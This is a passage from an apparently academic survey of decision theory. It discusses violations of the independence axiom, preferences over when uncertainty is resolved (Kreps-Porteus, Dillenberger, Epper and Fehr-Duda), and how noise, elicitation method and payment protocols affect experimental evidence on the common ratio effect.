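If the rejected option can always count as part of the outcome, independence no longer rules anything out. To limit this, the philosopher John Broome proposed in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that we should treat two outcomes as different if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other.

In Broome's example, Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home because he thinks it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains. His preferences seem circular. Maurice can reply that staying at home after turning down Rome is different from staying at home after turning down the mountains. On Broome's rule, this reply succeeds only if it is reasonable to care about that sort of cowardice.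 If it isn't, the two ways of staying at home count as the same outcome, and Maurice is irrational.

The van passes this test easily, since everyone has reason to prefer having no money to having no money and a purchase they can't pay for. Painful regret and disappointment also seem to pass, because a bad feeling is part of how someone's life goes. Kilobug adds that other people may think less of someone who gambled away a sure prize. Their reaction can harm that person even if it is unreasonable. The harder case is a person who feels no regret or disappointment and hears no criticism, but counts "nothing, when I could have had 3000" as worse simply because the better option was there. Gustafsson's rule against caring merely about having passed up something free is the same kind of restriction as Broome's.

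Koch and colleagues discuss an example that shows why satisfying the axioms is not enough. In the example, which comes from Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil, a player of Russian roulette must choose between a one-in-six and a one-in-seven chance of death. The player gives each option credit only when it leads to survival and the other would have led to death, and gives the safer option half as much credit as the riskier one. If the two results are independent, the riskier option scores 5/42 and the safer one 3/42, so the player chooses the larger chance of death. Koch and colleagues apply the same formula to a judge deciding whether to release someone before trial or demand cash bail. With the same odds, bail prevents a rearrest in 14% of cases and causes a rearrest in 12%. A judge might reasonably weigh the harm the court causes more heavily than the harm it prevents, and so release the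 person. Both rankings have the same mathematical form, but only the judge has a good reason for the unequal weights.

Broome's rule restores some content to independence, but nobody can then test for coherence without first judging which preferences are reasonable. Economists who define preference as choice, and people who think that no taste is unreasonable in itself, have no basis for such a judgment. The rule also can't settle the main dispute about risk, because the two sides disagree about whether it is reasonable to care about risk for its own sake.

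Commenters on kilobug's essay argued about this. One preferred earning 100 dollars to receiving it as a gift, and receiving it as a gift to stealing it. The commenter asked why, if it can matter how someone got the money, it can't also matter that they took a risk to get it. Another replied that whether a decision was risky depends on what the agent knew, and that the von Neumann–Morgenstern framework doesn't allow the agent's own knowledge to be part of the outcome. The first commenter thought this was a big restriction, since the framework presumably lets people care about what their loved ones know. The other answered that some limits are necessary, because if agents could have preferences over all their decisions, there would be no theorem to prove.

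### When there is nothing left to decide

The planning explanation applies only if people have another decision to make between choosing a lottery and learning its result. Many laboratory experiments leave no time for one, because the experimenter draws a number and pays the subjects within minutes of their choice. A commenter made this objection to kilobug, who had claimed that a certain prize in Allais's problems has extra value as information. The commenter wrote that the certainty probably lasts only a few seconds, with nothing else to decide in that time.

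Kilobug answered that there is no mention of time in the problems or the axiom, so a reader may reasonably allow for some delay. This argument is somewhat persuasive for hypothetical questions about large sums. Kahneman and Tversky noted that 3000 Israeli pounds was about the monthly income of a typical family, and someone who imagines receiving that much may well start to think about what to do with it. The argument is much less persuasive when subjects know they will be paid before they leave.

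Another commenter offered kilobug a weaker version of the claim. Avoiding risk may be a good rule of thumb because uncertainty usually leads people to prepare for the wrong thing, and people may keep following the rule even when there is nothing to prepare for. This could explain why subjects make the usual choices in a laboratory, but those choices would then be understandable mistakes.

Researchers can also separate planning from other motives for wanting to know early by changing what the lottery pays. Meissner and Pfeiffer (2017) distinguish uncertainty about income from uncertainty about consumption. Early news about income is useful because people can adjust their spending. If the lottery determines consumption itself, they have nothing to adjust, so anyone who still wants to know early must have another reason, such as anxiety. When the lottery pays income, planning is hard to tell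 apart from such motives by choices alone, as Chew and Ho observe.

The size of the prizes matters as well as the delay. Jain and Nielsen found frequent violations with prizes of at most 30 dollars, and it is hard to think of a commitment depending on so little money that many of their subjects would have had to make before the draw.

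## When people care how early uncertainty is resolved

A doctoral student is about to spend a month in France on a holiday he can no longer cancel. The examiners have graded his papers but haven't published the results. He can ask for his grade before he leaves or find out when he gets back. Chew and Epstein use this example to argue that a rational person could prefer either or have no preference. He will do the same things in France whatever his grade, so knowing it wouldn't help him plan. If he still prefers to hear it now, or to wait, he has what economists call an intrinsic preference about timing.

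Chew and Epstein also prove that an agent must satisfy expected utility theory if it keeps separability, never regrets its earlier plans and doesn't care when it learns the results of chance events. So an agent that violates independence, but ignores what might have been and still carries out its plans, must care in some way about when it learns those results.

### A function applied at the earlier date

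David Kreps and Evan Porteus published the standard model of these preferences in 1978. *The Resolution of Uncertainty in the Value and Probability Domains* (Lee, Ngangoue and Schotter, 2024) gives a very simple version with two dates. The agent has an ordinary utility function u for outcomes and a second function h. At the earlier date, it applies h to the expected utility of whatever it then faces. The value of a lottery is the average of these h values.

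Suppose the agent has a 50% chance of an outcome worth 100 units of utility and a 50% chance of one worth 0. Let h(x) = x².

- If the agent learns the result at the earlier date, it then faces either a certain 100 or a certain 0. The lottery is worth 0.5 × 100² + 0.5 × 0² = 5000.
- If it learns the result at the later date, it still faces an even chance at the earlier one, with an expected utility of 50. The lottery is worth 50² = 2500.

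The agent therefore prefers to know early. Chew and Epstein propose measuring the strength of this preference as a difference in probability. A late draw would be worth 5000 only if the chance of winning were about 71%, so this agent would accept a chance of winning 21 percentage points lower to avoid waiting.

With a square root in place of the square, the early draw is worth 5 and the late draw about 7.07, so the agent prefers to wait. Timing matters because early news spreads out the numbers that go into h. If h is convex, meaning that it curves upwards like the square, its average over those numbers is higher than its value at their midpoint. If h is concave, like the square root, its average is lower. If h is a straight line, the two are equal, so timing makes no difference and the model reduces to expected utility.

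The model still assumes independence within each date. If all the draws happen late, the agent ranks lotteries by their average u. If they all happen early, the agent ranks them by their average h(u), which is also an expected utility but with a different utility function. The model drops the assumption that the agent is indifferent to moving a draw from one date to the other, and so also drops the reduction of compound lotteries whose stages fall on different dates.

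This agent can make the usual common ratio choices, but only if the draws in the two problems happen at different dates. Let u(3000) = 0.85 and u(4000) = 1, and let h(x) = x² again. If the draw in the first problem happens late, the 80% chance of 4000 is worth 0.8² = 0.64, and the agent takes the sure 3000, worth 0.85² ≈ 0.72. If the draws in the second problem happen early, the 25% chance of 3000 is worth 0.25 × 0.72 ≈ 0.18 and the 20% chance of 4000 is worth 0.20, so the agent takes the 20% chance of 4000. An observer who ignored the dates would record a violation of independence. But laboratory subjects usually learn the results of both problems at the end of the same session, so the model can explain few of the violations found in laboratory experiments.

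### Lotteries in two stages

The economist Uzi Segal developed another approach that applies even when one stage immediately follows the other. Dillenberger (2010), in *Preferences for One-Shot Resolution of Uncertainty and Allais-Type Behavior*, replaces reduction with two assumptions from Segal's 1990 work. Under time neutrality, the agent doesn't care whether a draw happens in the first stage or the second, as long as that one draw settles everything. Under recursivity, an agent that prefers one single-stage lottery to another also prefers to have the better one in any branch of a two-stage lottery.

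An agent that meets both assumptions works backwards, as Sarin and Wakker's firm did, by replacing each second-stage lottery with a sure sum it considers equally good. It ranks lotteries the same way at both stages, and that ranking need not satisfy independence.

Take the theory of disappointment aversion that Faruk Gul published in 1991. In one version of it, the agent gives double weight to any outcome that falls short of the value of the lottery as a whole. When a lottery pays either one prize or nothing, only "nothing" falls short, so the scores are the same as for the agent who gave "nothing" double weight in the discussion of Gul and Lantto. With the same utilities as before, the sure 3000 scores 0.72 and the 80% chance of 4000 scores 0.67. A 25% chance of reaching each of these then scores as follows:

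| | Prize of 3000 | Prize of 4000 |
|---|---|---|
| Two stages: 25% chance of reaching the option | 0.103 | 0.25 × 0.67 / 1.75 ≈ 0.095 |
| One stage: same final probabilities | 0.103 | 0.111 |

The agent chooses the 3000 when the lotteries come in two stages and the 4000 when they come in one. Its choices match across forms (a) to (d) of the common ratio problem, so it violates only reduction, the principle that connects (d) to (e).

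The trader who offers to swap the prize on a ticket before the noon draw earns nothing from this agent, since it values the ticket with the gamble at 0.095 and the ticket with the 3000 at 0.103. But someone could charge the agent to combine the two draws into one, leaving it with the same chances of the same prizes and slightly less money. Paying for this is sensible if the agent finds waiting through two draws unpleasant, but harder to defend if it feels nothing between them.

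### One-shot resolution and the certainty effect

Dillenberger shows that a dislike of learning things in stages is closely related to Allais's choices. He considers two conditions.

- Preference for one-shot resolution: the agent never prefers a two-stage lottery to the single-stage lottery with the same final probabilities.
- Negative certainty independence: if the agent finds a risky lottery at least as good as a sure prize, it still does after someone mixes both with the same third lottery, in the same proportions.

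Negative certainty independence is a version of the certainty effect. Mixing can make the agent switch from the sure prize to the risky lottery, as in the usual common ratio choices, but never from the lottery to the sure prize. Expected utility theory rules out both switches.

The theorem is that, for an agent who works backwards in Segal's way and prefers more money to less, the two conditions are equivalent.

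The condition on mixtures implies the one on timing. An agent facing any two-stage lottery replaces each second-stage lottery with an equally good sure sum. Each sum is only one possible result of the first draw, so it lacks the appeal of certainty. Negative certainty independence then implies that the agent is no worse off if we replace one of the sums with the original lottery. Repeating this for every branch gives the single-stage lottery with the original probabilities, which is therefore at least as good for the agent as the two-stage lottery. In the table, the mixture scores 0.095 with the gamble's sure equivalent and 0.111 with the gamble itself.

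For the other direction, suppose negative certainty independence fails. Then the agent prefers some mixture containing a lottery's sure equivalent to the same mixture containing the lottery itself. We can build a two-stage lottery that has this lottery in one branch and resolves all the other branches in the first stage. The agent values the two-stage lottery as though it contained the sure equivalent, and so prefers it to the one-shot version.

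The theorem also bears on Wakker's agent, who left the envelope with the noon result shut. That envelope holds only partial information, since it doesn't reveal how the 80% gamble would turn out. Dillenberger proves that an agent with a preference for one-shot resolution always values complete information most, even when it can act on what it learns. Such an agent may refuse partial information such as the noon result, but it never refuses complete information.

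Few of the established alternatives to expected utility meet these conditions. Rank-dependent theories, including Buchak's, meet them only when they coincide with expected utility. Consider an agent with the risk function r(p) = p², who values money in proportion to its amount. It has an even chance of 1000 or a second gamble, which offers about a 71% chance of 2000 and which it finds exactly as good as 1000. Working backwards, it values the whole at 1000. If a single draw settles everything, Buchak's formula gives only about 854. This agent would rather learn in stages, for the same reason that Doody's cautious agent would pay to avoid a coin toss between equally good options.

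Dillenberger saw the theorem as a way to use the plentiful evidence from Allais's problems to predict behaviour over time, on which there was little evidence. He cites an experiment by John Conlisk in which 119 of 236 subjects violated expected utility, only 16 of them by switching towards the safer option. Negative certainty independence forbids that switch, but Jain and Nielsen found it more common than the opposite one. If these switches express stable preferences, people who make them and evaluate lotteries in Segal's way should sometimes want to learn the outcome in stages.

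### Something may go wrong before the money arrives

Probability weighting can also produce a taste for late news, without a separate function for timing. Epper and Fehr-Duda, in *Risk in Time*, start from the thought that a promised future payment is never quite certain, because something may go wrong before it arrives. They combine this with a weighting function w, which plays the same part as Buchak's risk function and has the property that produces the common ratio effect. For such a function, the weight of a combined probability is larger than the product of the separate weights:

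w(p × s) > w(p) × w(s)

Here p is the chance of winning and s is the chance that the payment comes through.

The agent prefers the draw to happen at the payment date, because it then learns about both risks together and applies w once, to p × s. If the draw happens now, the agent faces the risks in two stages and multiplies two weights, which gives a smaller number.

Let w(p) = (p + p²)/2, as in the earlier example of Buchak's theory. Suppose the agent has a 50% chance of winning 4000, payable in a year, and thinks there is a 10% chance that something will go wrong and the prize won't be paid. With a late draw, the combined probability of being paid is 45%, and the gamble is worth 0.326 × 4000 ≈ 1305. With an immediate draw, it is worth 0.375 × 0.855 × 4000 ≈ 1283. The agent would give up about 22 to have the draw late.

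Epper and Fehr-Duda use the same assumptions to explain seven findings about risk and delay, including why people often seem more willing to take risks when the results are far off. They hold the preference parameters fixed and estimate only s, which is typically around 0.9 a year. Participants who said they were unsure of receiving future payments had lower estimated values of s, which is some evidence that the estimates measure what they should.

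In their model, agents dislike gradual resolution only for some sequences of draws, such as those in which each stage either eliminates the agent or leaves everything still possible. One would expect this restriction from Dillenberger's result about rank-dependent theories. The prediction that agents prefer late news also holds only if nothing else, such as anxiety or the need to plan, makes them want to know sooner.

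### Actions that nobody sees

When someone wants early news, an observer can rarely be sure that the person has no use for it. Ergin and Sarver return to their example of a woman who may get a promotion in a few years, and suppose that she has no savings and can't borrow, so she can't spend more now even if she learns that the promotion is coming. But she might still choose a different sofa, or prepare herself mentally for a disappointment.

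They prove that, under fairly general conditions, anyone who prefers early resolution can be modeled as taking a hidden action between the early and late news. The Kreps-Porteus model with a convex h is a special case.

The squared function is an example. Suppose h plays no part, but the agent privately chooses a level of preparation a, and an outcome with utility v then yields 2av − a². If the agent learns early that it will get the 100, it chooses a = 100, which yields 10,000. If it learns that it will get nothing, it chooses a = 0, which yields 0. The average is 5000. If it must prepare before it knows, its best choice is a = 50, and the average is 2500. These are the values from the Kreps-Porteus example, so choices between early and late draws cannot distinguish an agent who simply likes to know early from one who is privately preparing.

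This interpretation doesn't explain a preference for late news, because an agent whose only concern is preparing, like the one deciding on the van, has no reason to refuse free news.

Some hidden actions can be detected from a person's other choices. If a student wants early news only to avoid the effort of comparing schools that may turn out to be unavailable, the preference should disappear when she has nothing left to choose, but it should remain if she wants the news because she is anxious.

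The difference also matters to whoever assigns the school places. Holding the whole procedure earlier would help students who need to find housing, but not those who want to avoid needless comparisons. The latter would benefit from hearing which schools are available before ranking them.

### Waiting five weeks for a coin toss

To isolate the intrinsic preference, experimenters therefore have to make the news useless. Meissner and Pfeiffer did this by rewarding 61 people, most of them undergraduates in Berlin, with leisure rather than money. Participants returned to the laboratory one week after the first session and again four weeks after that. Each time, they spent 90 minutes partly watching YouTube and partly moving sliders on a screen, a task chosen because it was dull. A coin toss decided whether the last session would be almost all sliders or almost all YouTube. Participants could have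 the toss at the end of the first session or five weeks later, and the experimenters varied how much extra work an early toss required.

On average, participants would give up 4.52% of their total leisure to learn the result early, but the median was zero. About 59% were roughly indifferent, with premiums below 2%. Another 26% would give up between 2% and 10%, and 15% would give up more. No one had a strong preference for the late toss.

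These premiums are far smaller than those economists have assumed in finance, where descendants of the Kreps-Porteus model help explain share prices. Meissner and Pfeiffer cite a calculation that people in one well-known model would give up 31% of their lifetime consumption to learn everything now. In such models, a person's taste for early news depends on their attitudes to risk and to spreading consumption over time. The experimenters measured these attitudes separately and used them to predict each person's premium, but the predictions did not correlate significantly with the actual premiums. The sample of 61 is small, and people may not care much about minutes of YouTube. Still, the result suggests that some people want early news for its own sake, though not for the reason in the model.

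### All at once or bit by bit

Zarate-Pina (2021), in *Preferences over timing of uncertainty under risk and ambiguity*, compared early with late resolution and one-shot with gradual resolution in the same online experiment. The 121 students chose between lotteries with a £15 prize. An early draw came straight after the choices and a late one 30 minutes later. In a gradual lottery, students first learned whether the number on the drawn ball was above or below a certain value, which changed their chances of winning, and then got the result 30 minutes later. Everyone had to stay until the end, so an early draw didn't let anyone leave sooner.

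Between about 70% and 85% of the students chose early over late resolution, depending on the lottery. To find out how many really cared, the experimenter offered an extra 50 pence for the other option. Only 11% to 27% kept to the same choice whichever option carried the bonus. Preferences between early and gradual resolution were stronger, with 32% to 61% keeping to their choice. But when the odds were known, the sample was split fairly evenly between those who preferred one-shot resolution and those who preferred to learn in stages, so Dillenberger's condition can describe at most some of them.

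In an experiment by Lee and colleagues, a clear majority preferred gradual resolution, but this result depended on what the uncertainty was about. The researchers showed 200 participants three cards and told them that the computer would remove two at random. In one version, the cards showed sums of money, such as 40, 60 and 80 credits, and participants received the amount on the last card. In the other, the cards showed a 40%, 60% or 80% chance of winning 100 credits. Participants could have both cards removed at once, or one first and the other 15 seconds later.

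| Cards show | One card at a time | Both at once | Don't care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 76.2% | 19.1% | 4.7% |
| Chance of winning | 44.3% | 48.7% | 7.0% |

In the Kreps-Porteus model, a concave h would explain the choices about money, because removing one card at a time delays part of the news. But the same h should lead to the same choice when the cards show probabilities. Instead, 43% of participants mostly chose gradual resolution for money and one-shot resolution for probabilities. The preferences were not very strong, as the 51 people in a follow-up asked for an average of about 64 cents to change their choice about money and 40 cents to change their choice about probabilities.

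Lee and colleagues suspect that people remove the cards one by one so they can keep hoping, and that they care more about this when the prizes seem further apart. In a version with four cards, participants who had just seen the best card disappear became more likely to want the remaining uncertainty resolved at once. In another version, which presented the payoffs as losses, more people wanted to know everything at once.

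Preferences about timing also varied with the setting in other experiments. Dillenberger describes one by Bellemare and colleagues in which each participant chose an amount to invest and had to keep it the same for three periods. Those who expected to hear the result after each period invested less than those who would hear only the total, which suggests a dislike of gradual news. Lee and colleagues report that people facing a possible electric shock preferred to learn the outcome all at once, while most experiments with pleasant prizes found a preference for gradual resolution. They also describe an experiment by Kirby Nielsen (2020), in which people wanted to wait when the draws had yet to happen, but wanted to know sooner when the experimenter had already determined the result and not yet revealed it.

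## When choices reflect noise or the way the question is asked

People often answer the same question differently when they face it twice, so some violations of independence are bound to be accidents rather than effects of a taste for certainty, a pending purchase or a wish to hear news early. In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues, 2024), 115 students in Zurich chose from each pair of lotteries 11 times. They picked the same option all 11 times in only 42% of cases, and every student was inconsistent at least once.

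### How errors imitate the common ratio effect

People make more errors when two options are closer in value, and dividing the chances of winning by four brings the options closer. The usual answer to this worry, that careless people would switch in both directions equally often, therefore doesn't hold, because it assumes people are equally careless in both common ratio problems.

A common way to represent this is the logistic choice rule. If the safer option has an advantage of d in expected utility, the agent picks it with probability

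1 / (1 + e^(−k·d))

Here k sets how reliable the agent is. At k = 0 the agent picks at random, and when k is large it almost always takes the better option.

Suppose an agent has u(0) = 0, u(3000) = 0.84 and u(4000) = 1. In the first problem, the sure 3000 has an advantage of 0.84 − 0.80 = 0.04. In the second, the 25% chance of 3000 has an advantage of 0.21 − 0.20 = 0.01. With k = 30, the agent picks the safer option 77% of the time in the first problem and 57% of the time in the second. If its errors in the two problems are independent, it picks the safer option first and the riskier one second 33% of the time, and does the reverse 13% of the time. An experimenter would see the usual violation more than twice as often as its opposite, although the agent's utilities obey independence.

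An agent with u(3000) = 0.76 shifts the other way, picking the safer option 23% of the time in the first problem and 43% in the second. Errors move both agents' choices closer to an even split, so the direction of the shift depends on whether u(3000) is above or below 0.8 for most people. Experimenters have usually set the sure sum so that most people take it, and in that case errors produce the usual effect.

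A single agent of this kind never reverses its majority choice, because the preferred option's advantage shrinks but doesn't change sign. In a mixed population, however, the majority choice can reverse. Let k = 100, and suppose 60% of people have u(3000) = 0.84 and the other 40% have u(3000) = 0.30. The first group takes the safer option 98% of the time in the first problem and 73% in the second, while the second group almost never takes it. Overall, the safe share falls from 59% to 44%, so the majority choice changes without any change in people's underlying preferences.

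This kind of noise can't explain the whole shift, however. If k is the same in both problems, dividing the chances by four can cut an agent's probability of choosing the safer option by at most about 30%, and the same limit applies to the share of a mixed group choosing it. The 80% who took the sure 3000 in Kahneman and Tversky's first problem could therefore have fallen to about 56% in the second, but the actual figure was 35%. Noise could explain the rest only if people were also much more erratic in the second problem than the smaller advantage implies.

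### Two models of a noisy agent

Another model of noise doesn't produce the effect. Suppose an agent's u(3000) varies from moment to moment, but the agent always maximises expected utility given the current value. It takes the safer option in either problem whenever that value is above 0.8. If this happens 77% of the time, the agent chooses the safer option 77% of the time in both problems, and between the two problems it switches from safer to riskier 18% of the time and from riskier to safer 18% of the time.

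Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, argue that this is the proper way to add noise to expected utility. The logistic rule in effect adds a separate error to the value of each lottery, so the agent's ranking at any moment almost never satisfies independence. It can also make the agent choose a clearly worse lottery. With k = 30, the agent above would pick a 19% chance of 4000 over a 20% chance of 4000 about 43% of the time. Most people do better. Lucia (2023), in *What Drives Violations of the Independence Axiom?*, included six pairs in which one lottery was unambiguously worse, and only 32 of 300 subjects picked the worse one more than once.

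Varying utilities can't explain all errors either, since people find some comparisons harder than others. Real errors probably include both kinds, so it is hard to say how large a common ratio effect to expect from noise.

### Asking for a sum instead of a choice

McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, tried to avoid the problem by asking people for valuations. With Kahneman and Tversky's numbers, their two tasks would be:

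- Name the sum that, if certain, is exactly as good as an 80% chance of 4000.
- Name the sum that, with a 25% chance of receiving it, is exactly as good as a 20% chance of 4000.

Under expected utility, both sums have a utility of 0.8, so they should be the same. Someone with a real common ratio preference should name a larger sum in the second task, because the sum is no longer certain. People will make errors in both tasks, but if they are as likely to go too high as too low, the errors should cancel out across a large group.

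In an online experiment with 900 participants, McGranaghan and colleagues found no systematic preference of this kind, although individuals differed a good deal. They also gave the same people ordinary pairs of choices and showed that noise could produce the common ratio effect even in people whose valuations revealed no such preference.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid object that errors in valuations need not cancel out. Suppose utility is the square root of money, scaled so that u(4000) = 1, and the agent makes errors of 0.04 in utility, up or down with equal probability. The correct answer to both tasks is 2560. In the first task, the agent names 2822 or 2310, which average 2566. In the second task, the agent has only a 25% chance of receiving the sum, so the same error shifts the utility of the sum named by 0.16. The agent names 3686 or 1638, which average 2662. The averages suggest a common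 ratio preference that the agent doesn't have. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that, with suitable errors, agents who maximise expected utility could produce any pair of positive averages.

In this example, though, errors produce an apparent effect, and McGranaghan and colleagues found none. To hide a real preference, errors would have to distort the sums more in the first task than in the second. McGranaghan and colleagues also counted how many people named a larger sum in the second task and how many a smaller one. Counting avoids the problem with averages, but the counts depend on how each person's two errors are related. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues add that people's valuations of gambles often disagree with their choices between them, so a preference that is absent from one may still appear in the other.

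### Majorities and response times

Echenique and Tserenjigmid would keep using choices but require stronger evidence of a violation. They count a violation only if the majority chooses the safer option in the first problem and the riskier one in the second, or the reverse. *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, 2023) examined 143 experimental designs and found the usual effect in 59%, the reverse effect in 10% and neither in 30%. When Echenique and Tserenjigmid apply their majority test to these results, 41% of the designs show the usual effect and 7% the reverse. In the choices that McGranaghan and colleagues collected, each direction accounts for 10%.

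The majority test is fair to a single noisy agent but can mislead when applied to a group, as the mixed population shows. Echenique and Tserenjigmid acknowledge that most published results are compatible with expected utility if one allows any mixture of people and any pattern of errors, so long as each person picks the better option at least half the time. But they argue that such a lenient standard would almost never detect a real violation. They simulated 10,000 experiments with noisy agents who follow prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's alternative to expected utility, in which people distort probabilities. The lenient standard detected the violation in 3 experiments and the majority test in 9,727.

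They also calculated how often an agent with such preferences, and no noise, would show the effect if experimenters chose the prizes and probabilities arbitrarily. The agent showed it in only 383 of 3,645 combinations. In the rest, one option was so attractive that the change in probabilities didn't alter the choice. An experiment that uses a wide range of prizes and probabilities may therefore find few reversals even if everyone violates independence. Using only the traditional numbers will make the effect look more general than it is.

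Alós-Ferrer and colleagues avoid the problem of mixed populations by studying each person separately. They asked every question 11 times and recorded how long each answer took. People tend to decide faster when they have a stronger preference, so response times help separate a real preference from a run of errors. The researchers infer that a person prefers the safer option only if, whatever time limit is set, the person chose it at least as often as the riskier one within that limit. If someone picks the safer option seven times and the riskier one four times, but those four choices were the fastest, they draw no conclusion.

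This condition yielded a preference in nearly 90% of cases. The experiment included three common ratio problems, each similar to a choice between a sure 16 Swiss francs and an 80% chance of 21. When the safer option was certain, 9% to 14% of participants preferred the riskier one. When the experimenters scaled down both chances, 52% to 65% did. Errors can't easily explain this change, because the method allows for a very wide range of errors and doesn't assume any particular utility function.

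This is the best evidence that many people really have common ratio preferences, at least with prizes and chances close to the traditional ones. It doesn't show that they would violate independence in the same direction with other prizes and chances. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) later surveyed a wider range of both in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* and found regular patterns that no leading alternative to expected utility could explain. So even the researchers who argued that noise could produce the standard effect don't think expected utility plus noise describes everything people do.

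### Violations and confidence

If violations come from hard comparisons, people should feel less sure of the choices involved. Lucia tested this by asking subjects to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after every choice. Subjects compared a sure $7 with each of 17 lotteries over prizes of $1, $7 and $20. Lucia then mixed both options with a third lottery in three different proportions. Under independence, a subject's choice should stay the same after each mixing. About 57% of the comparisons were consistent with independence in two versions of the experiment, and 52% were in a third version, which varied the lottery mixed in. Confident and quick choices were more likely to obey independence.

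One interpretation is that people have settled preferences, which obey independence, over some pairs of lotteries and no settled preference over the others. This resembles Levi's account, on which the choices in Allais's problems reveal no strict preference. But Levi's agent falls back on the option with the best worst outcome, which here would be the sure $7. When Lucia's subjects were unconfident, they tended instead to violate independence by choosing the risky lottery over the certain sum.

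Ordinary errors could also produce some of these violations. If each person has a stable preference but picks the wrong option 13% of the time, two choices that should match will differ about 23% of the time. Two answers to the same question will differ equally often, slightly less than the quarter to a third of the time that Starmer reports.

Errors can also explain why people who choose the risky lottery contradict themselves more often, if most people prefer the sure sum. If 80% prefer it and people choose by mistake 13% of the time, more than a third of those who pick the risky lottery do so by mistake, and they are likely to choose differently next time. People who first chose the risky lottery would then contradict themselves in about 41% of later comparisons, and people who first chose the sure sum in about 16%. Jain and Nielsen's figures were almost 40% and about 15%. The 80% is an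 assumption, so the match doesn't prove that their subjects were only making errors, but a difference between these two rates is not by itself evidence that people prefer to violate independence in one direction.

### Choosing between two and ranking twenty

The way an experimenter asks also affects the answers. *Ranking versus Choice in the Elicitation of Preferences*, by Graham Loomes and co-authors, compares two ways of finding out which lottery someone prefers. Subjects chose between pairs of lotteries and also ranked twenty strips of card, each showing a lottery or a sure sum, from best to worst. If each subject has a single preference ordering, both methods should reveal the same preferences.

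One common ratio problem offered a sure £6 or an 80% chance of £9, and then a 25% chance of £6 or a 20% chance of £9. The 153 subjects answered as follows:

| | Choosing between pairs | Ranking twenty options |
|---|---|---|
| Safer option both times | 18 | 15 |
| Safer, then riskier | 62 | 27 |
| Riskier, then safer | 13 | 37 |
| Riskier option both times | 60 | 74 |

The pairwise choices show a strong common ratio effect, but the rankings don't. The same was true of the other three problems in this experiment. In two further experiments, ranking usually weakened the effect but didn't always remove it.

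A 1988 theory by the economist Ariel Rubinstein may explain this. In this theory, people ignore probabilities that look similar and compare the prizes instead. A 25% chance and a 20% chance look much the same, so they choose £9 over £6. A certainty and an 80% chance look different, so they take the risk into account. Someone sorting twenty options sees probabilities across the whole scale and may be less inclined to treat 20% and 25% as equal.

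The theory also predicts that some people will choose in circles. They might prefer a 20% chance of £9 to a 25% chance of £6, and a 15% chance of £15 to a 20% chance of £9, because the chances in each pair look similar. But 25% and 15% look different enough that the same people might choose the 25% chance of £6 over the 15% chance of £15. Of 159 people who answered all three questions, 17 chose in this circle and 5 in the opposite one. This result gives the theory some support, but 17 people are too few to show that it accounts for most of the 62 in the table.

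People still depart from expected utility when they rank options. In the third experiment, people ranked a sure £10, a lottery with a 45% chance of £20 and a 25% chance of £10, and a mixture of the two. Under independence, the mixture can be neither better than both nor worse than both. Of the 91 people, 35 ranked it above both and 10 ranked it below both. Induced preferences can't explain the 35, because an agent who has to plan around a lottery never prefers a mixture to both of its parts.

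Schneider and Shor (2016), in *The Common Ratio Effect in Choice, Pricing, and Happiness Tasks*, also found that answers to common ratio problems depend systematically on whether people choose between the options, price them or rate how happy they would be with them. It isn't obvious which of these methods to treat as correct and which as distorted. To study how someone will choose between two options, it is perhaps best to offer them two, even if their answer would change in a longer list.

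### Paying for one answer in many

Under the random lottery incentive system, experimenters pay subjects for one randomly drawn answer. This costs less than paying for every answer. It also keeps subjects from getting richer during the session, since added wealth might change how they feel about risk. But each answer is unlikely to affect what a subject is paid. Lucia's subjects each made 74 choices and had a one in ten chance of being paid for one of them, so any given answer had a 1 in 740 chance of counting.

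The economist Charles Holt pointed out a further, logical difficulty in 1986. Suppose one of n questions asks for a choice between A and B. Let R be the lottery that the subject's other answers produce if the draw selects one of them.

1. If the subject answers A, they get A with probability 1/n and R otherwise.
2. If they answer B, they get B with probability 1/n and R otherwise.
3. A subject who considers the whole session, and multiplies the chances through, is therefore choosing between two mixtures that share the same third lottery.
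4. By the independence axiom, they rank these mixtures as they rank A and B, so their answer shows their preference between A and B. Without the axiom, it may not.

The method also works if subjects treat each question in isolation, as though it were the only one. But without isolation, an experiment meant to test independence can hide violations of it. Take the agent who gives "nothing" double weight, with u(3000) = 0.72 and u(4000) = 1. Asked one question at a time, it takes the sure 3000 and then the 20% chance of 4000. Now suppose it answers both questions and a coin toss decides which one counts. The four possible pairs of answers score as follows:

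| First problem | Second problem | Score of the whole session |
|---|---|---|
| 3000 for sure | 25% chance of 3000 | 0.327 |
| 3000 for sure | 20% chance of 4000 | 0.329 |
| 80% chance of 4000 | 25% chance of 3000 | 0.332 |
| 80% chance of 4000 | 20% chance of 4000 | 0.333 |

The agent does best to take the riskier option both times, so the experimenter records no violation. The payment system can't produce a false violation, because an agent that maximises expected utility answers each question truthfully whether or not it considers the whole session. Once we allow for errors, violations are therefore still evidence against expected utility, but their frequency may be misleading, and so may any estimate of which rival theory fits best.

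Glenn Harrison and Todd Swarthout (2014), in *Experimental Payment Protocols and the Bipolar Behaviorist*, criticise researchers who rely on independence when they pay subjects but reject it when they analyse the answers. Researchers usually defend this practice by saying that subjects consider each question in isolation, which is only partly true. Baillon, Halevy and Li (2022), in *Randomize at Your Own Risk*, studied ambiguity aversion, the dislike of bets with unknown odds. Suppose a subject bets on red in one question and black in another, using the same urn of red and black balls, and a fair draw decides which bet counts. The subject then has an even chance of winning, whatever the urn contains. A subject who notices this has no reason to avoid the two bets and will look indifferent to ambiguity. The results suggest that about half of the ambiguity-averse subjects combined their choices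 in this way and half isolated them.

People may find it harder to combine 198 questions about known odds than a few bets on one urn, so the proportion could be quite different in the Zurich experiment. Giving each subject a single paid task avoids this problem, but it rules out asking the same question 11 times, which is the best way to separate preferences from noise.

### Letting people change their minds

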